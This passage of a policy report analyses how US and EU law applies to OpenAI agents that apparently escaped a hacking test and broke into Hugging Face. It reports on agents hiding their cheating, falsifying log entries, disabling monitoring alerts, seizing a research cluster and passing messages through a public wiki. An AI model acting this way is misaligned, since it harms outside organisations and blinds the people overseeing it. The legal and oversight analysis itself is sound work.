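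Kokotajlo's other recommendation was that AI companies cut the share of their computing power spent on AI research and development to something like 10%. The rest could go to safety research and serving customers. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend about half of their computing power on research and development, in which case his proposal would cut that use by about 80%. He argued that the federal government should intervene because the companies' leaders had endorsed slower progress without delivering it. To enforce such a limit, the government would need reliable data on how each company uses its chips, and would have to decide whether testing a model for safety counts as research.

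Gaudette said that AI makes attacks on industrial systems faster and puts them within reach of less skilled people, though it is not necessarily creating new ways to attack. He gave the example of a failed attack on the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system directed the attacker towards the controls and quickly tried thousands of passwords, but the utility had replaced its default ones. Many small American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks properly. Gaudette urged Congress to update the laws on sharing threat information and to give operators a clearer federal contact during an attack.

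This was the least dramatic advice of the afternoon and probably the easiest to enact, and it requires nothing of AI developers. The bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act, a similarly mild House bill introduced earlier in the month, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish standards and best practices for organisations that deploy agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

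Senators disagreed about whether stricter rules would give China an advantage. They spent much of their remaining time on liability, the subject that interested Hawley most.

### Who pays when an agent causes damage

Hawley argued that anyone who breaks something should pay for it. He called this a standard doctrine of American law and asked why it should not apply to AI developers. However, a victim who sues for negligence normally has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the victim has to prove only that the defendant's product or activity caused the harm.

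The difference matters a lot when the evidence of carelessness is in the developer's logs. Hugging Face would be in an unusually good position because OpenAI has published an account of the warnings it missed. The victim of a more secretive developer might never learn that there were warnings.

Ohm told the subcommittee that victims can already bring negligence and product-liability claims under state law, and that federal and state authorities can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Criminal law fits less well because it traditionally requires proof of intent. Blumenthal had written that the break-ins "could be considered a federal crime", but a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI meant to hack Hugging Face. Ohm expected a lot of confusing case law and thought a clear statute would be better.

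Ohm asked lawmakers to consider strict liability where AI agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. That would not have covered the Hugging Face breach that prompted the hearing, which injured nobody and hit a company that few people would call critical infrastructure. Hawley's rule, taken literally, would make OpenAI pay for the rebuilt servers and the forensic specialists. Ohm's proposal is easier to defend, since strict liability usually applies to especially dangerous activities, but it would leave the incidents that have happened so far to ordinary negligence law.

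Similar proposals existed before the hearing. LawAI has proposed strict liability for AI developers, and for some companies that deploy their models, over attacks on critical infrastructure and harms from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. It argues that victims will go uncompensated if they can sue only small, hostile attackers with little money. The argument is stronger when an AI agent acts on its own, because there is no human attacker to sue. Senator Dick Durbin's AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025) would create liability for developers and deployers. It went to the Judiciary Committee a year before the hearing.

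In July, Public Citizen (2026) traced the incident to OpenAI's own decisions, since the company determined the system's capabilities and designed the test. OpenAI staff had also seen agents reach the internet without permission weeks before the attack. Both points weaken the defense a developer might offer, that its agent did something nobody asked for or foresaw.

A more serious weakness of liability is that it depends on someone finding out about the incident. Kim's worry about unreported incidents applies here too, and a strict rule could make the problem worse. OpenAI voluntarily published a report that any plaintiff can now quote. A developer facing automatic liability for whatever it admits would have good reason to publish less, unless the law also required it to report. The threat of damages also deters less when the possible harm exceeds everything the company owns.

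Several parties acted without waiting for Congress. In a letter of August 4, state attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI that it might have broken state and federal laws, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, and asked it to preserve its records. They wrote that its products might pose an imminent risk of "substantial and irreparable harm". Irreparable harm is one of the things a court usually looks for before it grants an injunction. The Next Web counted 15 states behind the preservation request and 42 attorneys general behind a broader inquiry.

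On September 29, the day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that the Hugging Face breach violated the state's computer-access law. The group seeks an injunction barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, rather than money. Liu reported that OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious. The plaintiff does not appear to be one of the hacked companies, so the court may first have to decide whether the group is entitled to sue.

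An injunction of this kind would forbid something that is already largely illegal. Its value would be that a second breach would put OpenAI in violation of a court order, which a judge can punish much faster than a new lawsuit would allow.

### What the inquiry brought to light

The letters and the hearing produced few new facts about the breaches. OpenAI's answer mostly directed lawmakers to published documents, and the outside investigators' August report had already covered most of what Painter described. The biggest discovery of the autumn, the agents' use of public websites, came from outside researchers and Reuters. Blumenthal's footnotes cite METR, The New York Times, the researchers' site, a discussion forum and posts on X, but nothing from OpenAI's own files.

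Anthropic's answer is a partial exception because it put some details of the company's review in writing. A false statement to Congress can be a crime, so those details, and what OpenAI told Casar, carry more weight than a blog post would.

The inquiry was useful mainly for showing what the companies did not disclose. Before August, outsiders could only guess whether OpenAI and Anthropic counted how often their internal models overstepped their limits. Members of Congress then asked both companies about this directly, and neither gave a number. The lack of an answer is a better argument for a reporting duty than most of the testimony on September 30.

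On the eve of the hearing, Toh (2026) argued that the government must evaluate systemic failures in order to establish meaningful regulation. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, published his brief, *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*. In their letters so far, members of Congress have mostly asked each company about itself. An investigation of systemic failures would have to compare developers and their outside evaluators, because Irregular ran the tests in which Anthropic's models escaped and had also reported an unauthorised internet connection in a test of OpenAI's models.

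### The new Congress

Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 midterm elections and take control in January 2027. Hawley will lose his chairmanship, and the Democrats who could only write letters in August will be in the majority. Casar sits on the House Oversight Committee. Ramirez and Kim are the senior Democrats on the two subcommittees that questioned OpenAI over the breach, and members in that position often become chairs when their party takes control.

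A Democratic committee chair in the House could subpoena OpenAI and Anthropic for the logs and for answers to the questions they left unanswered. The new majority could also schedule the hearing that Casar asked Johnson for and require the chief executives to attend. Subpoenas are usually harder to issue in the Senate, but Hawley's interest in the subject makes him a plausible Republican partner for Democrats there.

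Enforcement would remain difficult. Criminal contempt cases go to the Justice Department, which answers to President Trump. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests* reported that his administration had said very little publicly about the rogue agents by the time of the August letters. The House could sue for the documents instead, but the models might easily be retired before the case ended.

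Bills that have not passed by early January, including the Stop Rogue AI Act and Durbin's liability bill, expire with the old Congress, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump complained in August that lawmakers wanted to regulate the AI industry "out of business", and neither party can override a veto alone. In the short term, the new majority is more likely to get documents than to pass a law, because its committee chairs can subpoena any company that ignored its questions when it was in the minority.

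## State reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois

No act of Congress specifically requires AI developers to report security incidents, but a California law, SB 53, has done so since January 1, 2026. The law was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold. The statute's text mostly supports that conclusion, largely because of the phrase "death or bodily injury". However, the conclusion is open to dispute for one kind of reportable incident that does not depend on injury.

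### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers a developer from the start of any training run that is expected to pass 10^26 operations, so a company can fall under the law before it has a finished model. Under the text, which AGORA reproduces, large developers (over $500 million in annual revenue) must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The framework has to cover the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the response to critical safety incidents, and the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight.

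"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

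A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

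The developer then has 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report to the office need only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether internal use was involved. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal that the public can also use, so Hugging Face could have filed a report itself. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from the public.

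Incident reports, whistleblower reports and the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use are all confidential and exempt from public records law. The office and the attorney general may share incident and whistleblower reports with the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The clause that allows this does not mention the internal-use summaries, which the office must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries cover only the assessments a developer has made, so they may contain little information if it has made few.

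Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code sets January 1, 2027 as the deadline for the office's first annual report. The report will give the public its first official information about the incidents the office has reviewed, in anonymised and aggregated form. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Because so few companies train frontier models, a detailed report would make them easy to identify, so the office may well publish little more than totals.

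The penalty of up to $1 million applies to a large developer that fails to report an incident or to follow its own framework. The second provision may turn out to be more useful. In September 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, said that OpenAI might have broken SB 53 with its latest releases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and the group said the company had not done so. The drawback of making such promises enforceable is that cautious legal departments will advise companies to promise less.

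### Testing the breach against the definition

The agents carried out a cyberattack without human direction and operated outside their developer's control, both of which had worried California's legislators. But under most of the categories, the result of the breach was not severe enough to qualify.

| Kind of incident | What happened | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights accessed, changed or stolen | Agents took private code, credentials and a user's file from a company that hosts models | Any reported theft of a frontier model's weights, and any injury |
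| Catastrophic risk materialises | An autonomous cyberattack | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control | Agents acted outside OpenAI's limits for days | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Agents hid their cheating and falsified some log entries | Arguably, proof of materially increased catastrophic risk |

The loss-of-control category fits the events almost perfectly, except that it requires death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. It does not cover an event that only destroys property, exposes private data or nearly causes much worse harm.

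The condition on stolen weights is stranger. If a foreign intelligence service copied an unreleased frontier model, the theft would not be reportable under that category unless someone was injured as a result, and by then the state would have lost its chance to prepare.

Lawmakers added this condition late in the drafting. The explainer *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* attributes the "death or bodily injury" wording to new amendments, and the San Francisco Public Press reported in September 2025 that lawmakers had weakened a provision on reporting hacking incidents. SB 53's whistleblower protections define "critical safety incident" slightly differently, also counting interference with a model's weights that causes property damage or loss. An employee can therefore warn the attorney general about an incident that the company has no duty to report.

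Public summaries made the bill sound broader. A 2025 press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, listed "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies would have to report. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, wrote that a company must notify the state if a critical safety incident occurs internally. Both descriptions are fair but incomplete, and a reader would reasonably have expected the law to cover what happened at Hugging Face.

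### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

Deception is the only category that can apply to a breach that hurts no one and does not cause enormous damage, so it is the best basis for arguing that OpenAI had to report.

The agents seem to have deceived their developer, since they tried to hide their cheating and falsified entries in some transcripts. OpenAI could answer that it saw no tampering with the logs its graders and monitors use. But the statute covers techniques used "to subvert" monitoring, which could include failed attempts.

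Read literally, SB 53's exception for evaluations does not cover deception that arises during a hacking test. It excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and the behaviour in question is deceiving the developer. ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test in which the attack began, was designed to elicit hacking. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that a test with safeguards switched off encourages every sort of circumvention, and that the exception exists so companies can run dangerous tests without reporting each one. The literal reading is probably better, since a legislature that wanted to exclude all evaluations could have said so.

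The hardest element to prove would be a material increase in catastrophic risk, which is defined by a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The state could argue that an unsupervised cyberattack by hundreds of agents fits the definition, and that the same agents could have done damage on that scale if they had attacked a hospital network. OpenAI could point to the modest losses, the agents' focus on how the test was graded, and its lack of any plan to release the main model involved. SB 53 does not specify a baseline for measuring the increase in risk. It also does not specify how certain a developer must be before its duty to report begins, so the developer makes the first judgement in private.

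A later event fits the category better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The exception for evaluations would not apply to an agent doing ordinary internal work. Lawyers could still dispute whether switching off a monitor is deceptive and how much catastrophic risk it demonstrates. If OpenAI reported the event to the state, the public would not know, because such reports are confidential.

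### California sues under older laws

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the breach on November 16, 2026. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and public nuisance statute, neither of which was written for AI, and does not cite SB 53.

The older laws offer stronger remedies. Boone reported that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers risky. SB 53 provides for neither remedy. In the complaint, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how closely it supervised its tests and of failing to comply with its own internal policies. If such a policy is part of a published framework, breaking it could also violate SB 53.

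According to the complaint, OpenAI told California Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had not given House Democrats a comparable number when they asked in August. Bonta's office opened its investigation in September and announced an investigative subpoena around the start of October, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Legal compulsion seems to have produced a figure that congressional letters could not, although Bonta still accuses the company of stonewalling. He says its responses to his subpoenas consisted of public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

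This is one side's account in a lawsuit, and "lost control" could describe anything from a stray web request to a break-in. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. The figure can still be compared with the state's January report. If that report lists only one or two incidents for the whole industry, the law does not cover most of what the companies themselves regard as a loss of control.

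An official incident report would also have given other states reliable facts. In August, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* said that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model in July, but OpenAI was testing the model and never planned to release it.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers who warn the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside their company. It does not cover warnings to outside evaluators, even though they have produced much of what the public knows about these incidents. Duball cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of the three said they had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood Research during the reviews of the breach. OpenAI said the three had mishandled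 sensitive information.

### OpenAI's proposal to extend the law

On August 21, a month after disclosing the breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), it was the first major AI developer to do so and had once opposed the law. The company said the state's framework should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

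OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It defines these as conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, to stop models from bypassing a company's internal controls.

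The important part of the proposal is the new definition, which requires no injury and applies to conduct that "could" compromise information. The emphasis on training and evaluation is slightly misleading, because SB 53's reporting duty does not require a model to be on the market, and the reporting form includes a question about internal use. There may be a gap for a model still in training that has not yet passed 10^26 operations. But moving the duty to an earlier stage would have changed nothing for the Hugging Face breach if the injury condition had stayed.

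That definition would cover Hugging Face, where the agents got past security controls and took private code. It would probably cover Anthropic's three breaches too, if the models could have reached confidential information. It would not obviously cover these events, all of which OpenAI or outside researchers have since described:

- agents using a German wiki as a message board, if they saw nothing confidential there
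- agents knocking one of OpenAI's own services offline in early July
- agents taking administrator control of OpenAI's research cluster on July 19

The last of these may be the summer's most alarming event, but the victim was OpenAI itself. The proposed protections against circumventing internal controls might make such an event less likely without requiring the company to report it.

OpenAI has used a broader standard in its own notices than the one it proposed for California. By September 30 it had notified 100 outside organisations about misaligned activity by its models, Duball reported. It sent notices when models had bypassed security controls, might have impaired an online service, or had otherwise harmed a third party's website. Under its California proposal, bypassing a control would not be enough without a threat to confidential information. The written-notice rule that OpenAI asked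 Congress for in September is also broader than that proposal, and California legislators could reasonably ask for a rule as broad.

### Whether SB 1047 would have caught it

In 2024 Wiener wrote SB 1047, a stricter bill that passed both chambers but was vetoed by Governor Gavin Newsom. Wiener now says the veto was a mistake, according to Pho.

*Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* (Zeff, 2025) recounts that technology leaders had warned the bill would stifle the American AI boom, and that Newsom raised similar concerns. His veto message also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. The July breaches do little to support that argument, since the agents came from one of the richest developers in the world. The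 law Newsom signed a year later also uses the same threshold as the vetoed bill, 10^26 operations.

Wiener's claim depends on what SB 1047 would have required companies to report. The enrolled text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covers any "artificial intelligence safety incident", meaning an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of several ways. A model might act autonomously in a way no user requested, its weights might be stolen or escape, technical or administrative controls might suffer a critical failure, or someone might use the model without authorisation to cause critical harm.

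The agents' attack fits the descriptions of autonomous behaviour and failed controls, and no injury is required. The difficulty for a prosecutor would be showing that the breach demonstrably increased the risk of "critical harm", which in most cases means mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A court might accept the objection that the breach only revealed a danger that already existed, but it might also find that agents with stolen credentials on 41 of another company's servers had plainly made serious harm more likely.

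Wiener is therefore probably right that SB 1047 would have given the state a better chance of getting a report. It would not have guaranteed one, because a developer could have disputed the risk of critical harm, much as it can dispute catastrophic risk under SB 53.

SB 1047 and SB 53 differ in both the length of their reporting deadlines and what starts the clock. If the clock had started on July 20, when OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, SB 1047 would have required a report to the attorney general within 72 hours, by July 23. SB 53, if it had applied, would have allowed until August 4. OpenAI told the public on July 21, so neither deadline would have produced an earlier disclosure. But SB 1047 would also have started the clock when a developer learned enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. If the security alert of June 27 had met that standard, the report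 would have been due by June 30, 11 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. That reading is generous, because the staff who saw the alert thought the test could continue.

The rest of SB 1047 would have helped less than its supporters might expect. Its central rule barred a developer from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it exempted use solely for training or "reasonable evaluation". OpenAI would have said that its cybersecurity tests qualified. The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down promptly, but OpenAI's main failure in July was not recognising what was happening, so it would have seen no reason to shut the model down.

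Two other provisions might have made a difference. A developer would have needed reasonable cybersecurity protections and a written safety protocol before training a model, and a yearly independent audit from 2026. An auditor who examined the test environment could have noticed that agents were able to reach the internet. SB 53 has no audit requirement, as Mission Local pointed out.

SB 1047 also had larger penalties. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the maximum for a first violation would have been $50 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. A California Assembly committee analysis from July 2025 called SB 53 a "light-touch approach" and narrower than its predecessor.

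Newsom's spokesperson Tara Gallegos defended the newer law, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law's text supports this only in part. The Department of Technology's yearly review covers the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but not the definition of a critical safety incident. The department can only advise, so the legislature would have to pass another bill to update the law.

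On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, reviving parts of SB 1047, including the idea of a "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). An order to agencies cannot change SB 53's definition of an incident. The only regulations SB 53 expressly lets the Office of Emergency Services adopt are those that accept a federal reporting standard in place of California's.

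### Sorting a larger number of reports

Lowering the threshold would bring the state many more reports, and someone would have to decide which ones matter. In *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer and colleagues (2026) list this triage among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They expect incidents to become more frequent and more consequential, and they want the state to make sure it receives enough information on the serious ones.

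Under the report's approach, California trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies then check the companies' claims. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group now works at OpenAI.

The office would currently have little to check. A developer's report needs only a short description of the event, and sending more information later is optional. SB 53 does not require the company to attach logs, name the organisations its model affected or say whether the model is still running, though these details would help an official decide within an hour whether to call anyone.

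If OpenAI's 80 losses of control and 100 notices to outsiders had all produced full reports, a small team could have missed the takeover of a research cluster among dozens of trivial events from that company alone. The state could require a brief notice for every unauthorised escape and a full report only when a model reaches someone else's system, disables monitoring or obtains administrator access. A monthly total of the minor events would still show whether a company was getting better or worse at containing its models.

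### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The San Francisco Public Press compared it with SB 53 that September and found that New York's lawmakers had largely preserved stiff fines while California's had weakened key provisions. But Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the act much closer to California's law before signing it in December 2025.

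| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act with amendments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Incident that demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | Injury, catastrophic harm, or deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Critical harm, or an incident that shows an increased risk of it | Close to SB 53's definition |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours |
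| Recipient | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general and the state's emergency services division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start date | Penalties from January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | Replaced by the amendments | January 1, 2027 |

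The RAISE Act could not have applied to the breach, because its duties begin almost six months afterward. It would probably not cover a similar breach in 2027 either. Its 72-hour deadline is much better than 15 days for an attack that lasts two and a half days, but it applies only to events that the law defines as incidents. The version that New York's legislature first passed would have been more likely to cover such a breach because, like SB 1047, it included events that showed an increased risk, as many near misses do.

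Illinois has also adopted a framework inspired by SB 53, according to Singer and colleagues. If a law of this kind includes the injury condition in its definition of an incident, it will not cover a breach like the one at Hugging Face, even with a shorter deadline or a larger fine.

### Attempts to preempt state laws

Congress could override all of these laws. A 2025 federal budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) concluded that state AI laws were "safe for now".

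Pressure on state AI laws then came from the executive branch. In September 2025 the Federal Communications Commission published a notice suggesting that it would try to preempt them under its own authority. Bonta joined 23 other attorneys general in opposing this, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). That December, President Trump signed an executive order to discourage state regulation. Such an order can direct federal lawyers to sue states or agencies to attach conditions to grants, but it cannot repeal a state law. SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, when Singer and colleagues published their advice on implementing it.

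SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Even without preemption, California's Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal reporting standard, set by statute or in a guidance document, that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer could then follow the federal standard instead of reporting to California, but violating that standard would also violate SB 53.

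In February, five months before the breach, Wiener suggested using SB 53 as the national model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) had already argued against the idea. The group wanted a federal law that would provide recourse against companies that release models posing unreasonable catastrophic risks. It also wanted agencies to be able to set binding standards, partly because it expected Congress to be slower than California's legislature to fix an outdated law.

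The July breaches strengthen that objection. California can fix its definition of an incident with one bill, and a major developer has already asked it to. If Congress copied the current definition and barred states from adopting stricter ones, California could no longer make that fix. A developer whose AI agents broke into another company without injuring anyone would then usually not have to report it anywhere in the United States.

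## The European Union's reporting duty and enforcement powers

OpenAI filed an official incident report about the Hugging Face breach with the EU's AI Office under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Act defines a reportable incident more broadly than California's SB 53 does, and the European Commission can do much more with a report than California can. But lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that a company is still testing.

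### What the Act counts as a serious incident

The reporting duty applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group once its training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and protect it against cyberattacks. The provider must also track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay".

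Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU's definition of a serious incident covers much that SB 53 leaves out. An incident can qualify without injuring anyone, and property damage does not have to reach $1 billion. But some harm has to occur, so if an AI agent tries to break into a hospital's computer systems and fails, the attempt is not a serious incident.

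The definition of "serious incident" also refers to AI systems, meaning products built around a model, while Article 55 regulates the models themselves. This mismatch probably makes little difference for an agent equipped with tools, which is a system in the ordinary sense. The vagueness of "serious" is a bigger problem. Euractiv notes that the law does not make clear how severe an event must be before the duty applies.

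### The Code of Practice and its deadlines

The Act requires reporting "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. The deadlines are in the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025. Developers can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act.

| What the incident involves | Deadline for the first report |
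|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period begins when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. The developer must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The reports must eventually cover the chain of events, the root cause and any related pattern of near misses.

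The Code also requires signatories to write a safety and security framework before releasing a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The framework must set out what will trigger an evaluation and how the signatory will reduce risks.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

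A company that doesn't sign the Code still has to obey the Act. It must show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means, and it can expect more questions about how it does so. When setting a fine, the Commission can give signatories credit for commitments they made under the Code. For the timing of incident reports, a non-signatory has only the phrase "without undue delay" as guidance. Meta has not signed the Code, and Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark model also broke into an outside system during an evaluation.

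### Whether the Hugging Face breach qualifies

The breach did not kill or injure anyone. Hugging Face might count as critical infrastructure on a generous reading, since so many developers depend on it. But the company repaired the damage, so the disruption was not irreversible. The cost of the repairs does not obviously amount to serious harm to property.

The fundamental-rights category is more promising. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, and EU law requires companies to keep personal data secure. If the user's file or the database credentials that the agents took exposed Europeans' personal data, the Commission could argue that the attack led to an infringement. OpenAI could reply that the definition requires an infringement as well as a victim, and that being hacked does not prove Hugging Face broke the law.

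The Code fits the breach much better because it explicitly lists cyberattacks. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20, so a five-day deadline would have expired on July 25. However, a voluntary code cannot broaden the Act's definition, so a developer that wanted to avoid reporting could argue that the deadline applies only to a cyberattack that also causes one of the four harms in Article 3(49).

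Legal commentators disagree on whether the Act required OpenAI to report the breach. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required even this report. Reporting was sensible for OpenAI either way, because it had already told the public about the breach and the Commission would soon be able to fine it.

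OpenAI's other incidents are a better test of the reporting duty. In September, independent researchers revealed that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. They said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. OpenAI had not reported its agents' use of the German wiki either.

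*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes the missing RubyGems report as one that the Act required. That is uncertain, because if the agents attempted an attack and achieved nothing, there may have been no harm to satisfy Article 3(49). Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty fairly narrowly, and the text allows that reading. The Commission had warned developers earlier in September to take incident reporting seriously, but that warning does not settle which incidents count as "serious".

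Companies therefore still decide how, when and what to report, as Fischer and Presta observed at the end of November in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026).

### From a question to a fine

The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since August 2, 2026 it has been able to take these steps:

1. **Request information.** Under Article 91, the Commission can require documents and answers by a fixed date. The request must state its purpose and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies.
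2. **Evaluate the model.** Article 92 lets the Commission test a model if the information it has received is not enough to judge compliance. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise it.
3. **Require mitigation.** If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can tell the provider to reduce that risk under Article 93. The provider can instead offer its own commitments, which the Commission can make binding and then close the matter.
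4. **Restrict, withdraw or recall the model.** Article 93 also covers removal from the EU market, in part or altogether.
5. **Impose a fine.** Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million for intentional or negligent violations. The percentage is the higher figure, and so the ceiling, once turnover exceeds €500 million. The Commission must first give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

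The Commission can fine a company for an inadequate answer to a formal request without first taking other steps, such as testing a model. A member of the House minority who writes to a company has no such power. If OpenAI answered a formal request from the Commission as incompletely as it answered House Democrats, that alone could lead to a fine.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, three weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2. Tech Policy Press pointed out at the time that the obligations already applied, so the Commission can argue that OpenAI was breaking an existing rule and that only the enforcement powers are new. OpenAI would presumably object to a fine for conduct that could not be fined when it happened. That objection would be weaker if the fine were for a failure that continued past August 2, such as still not having filed a report.

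### What the Commission has asked

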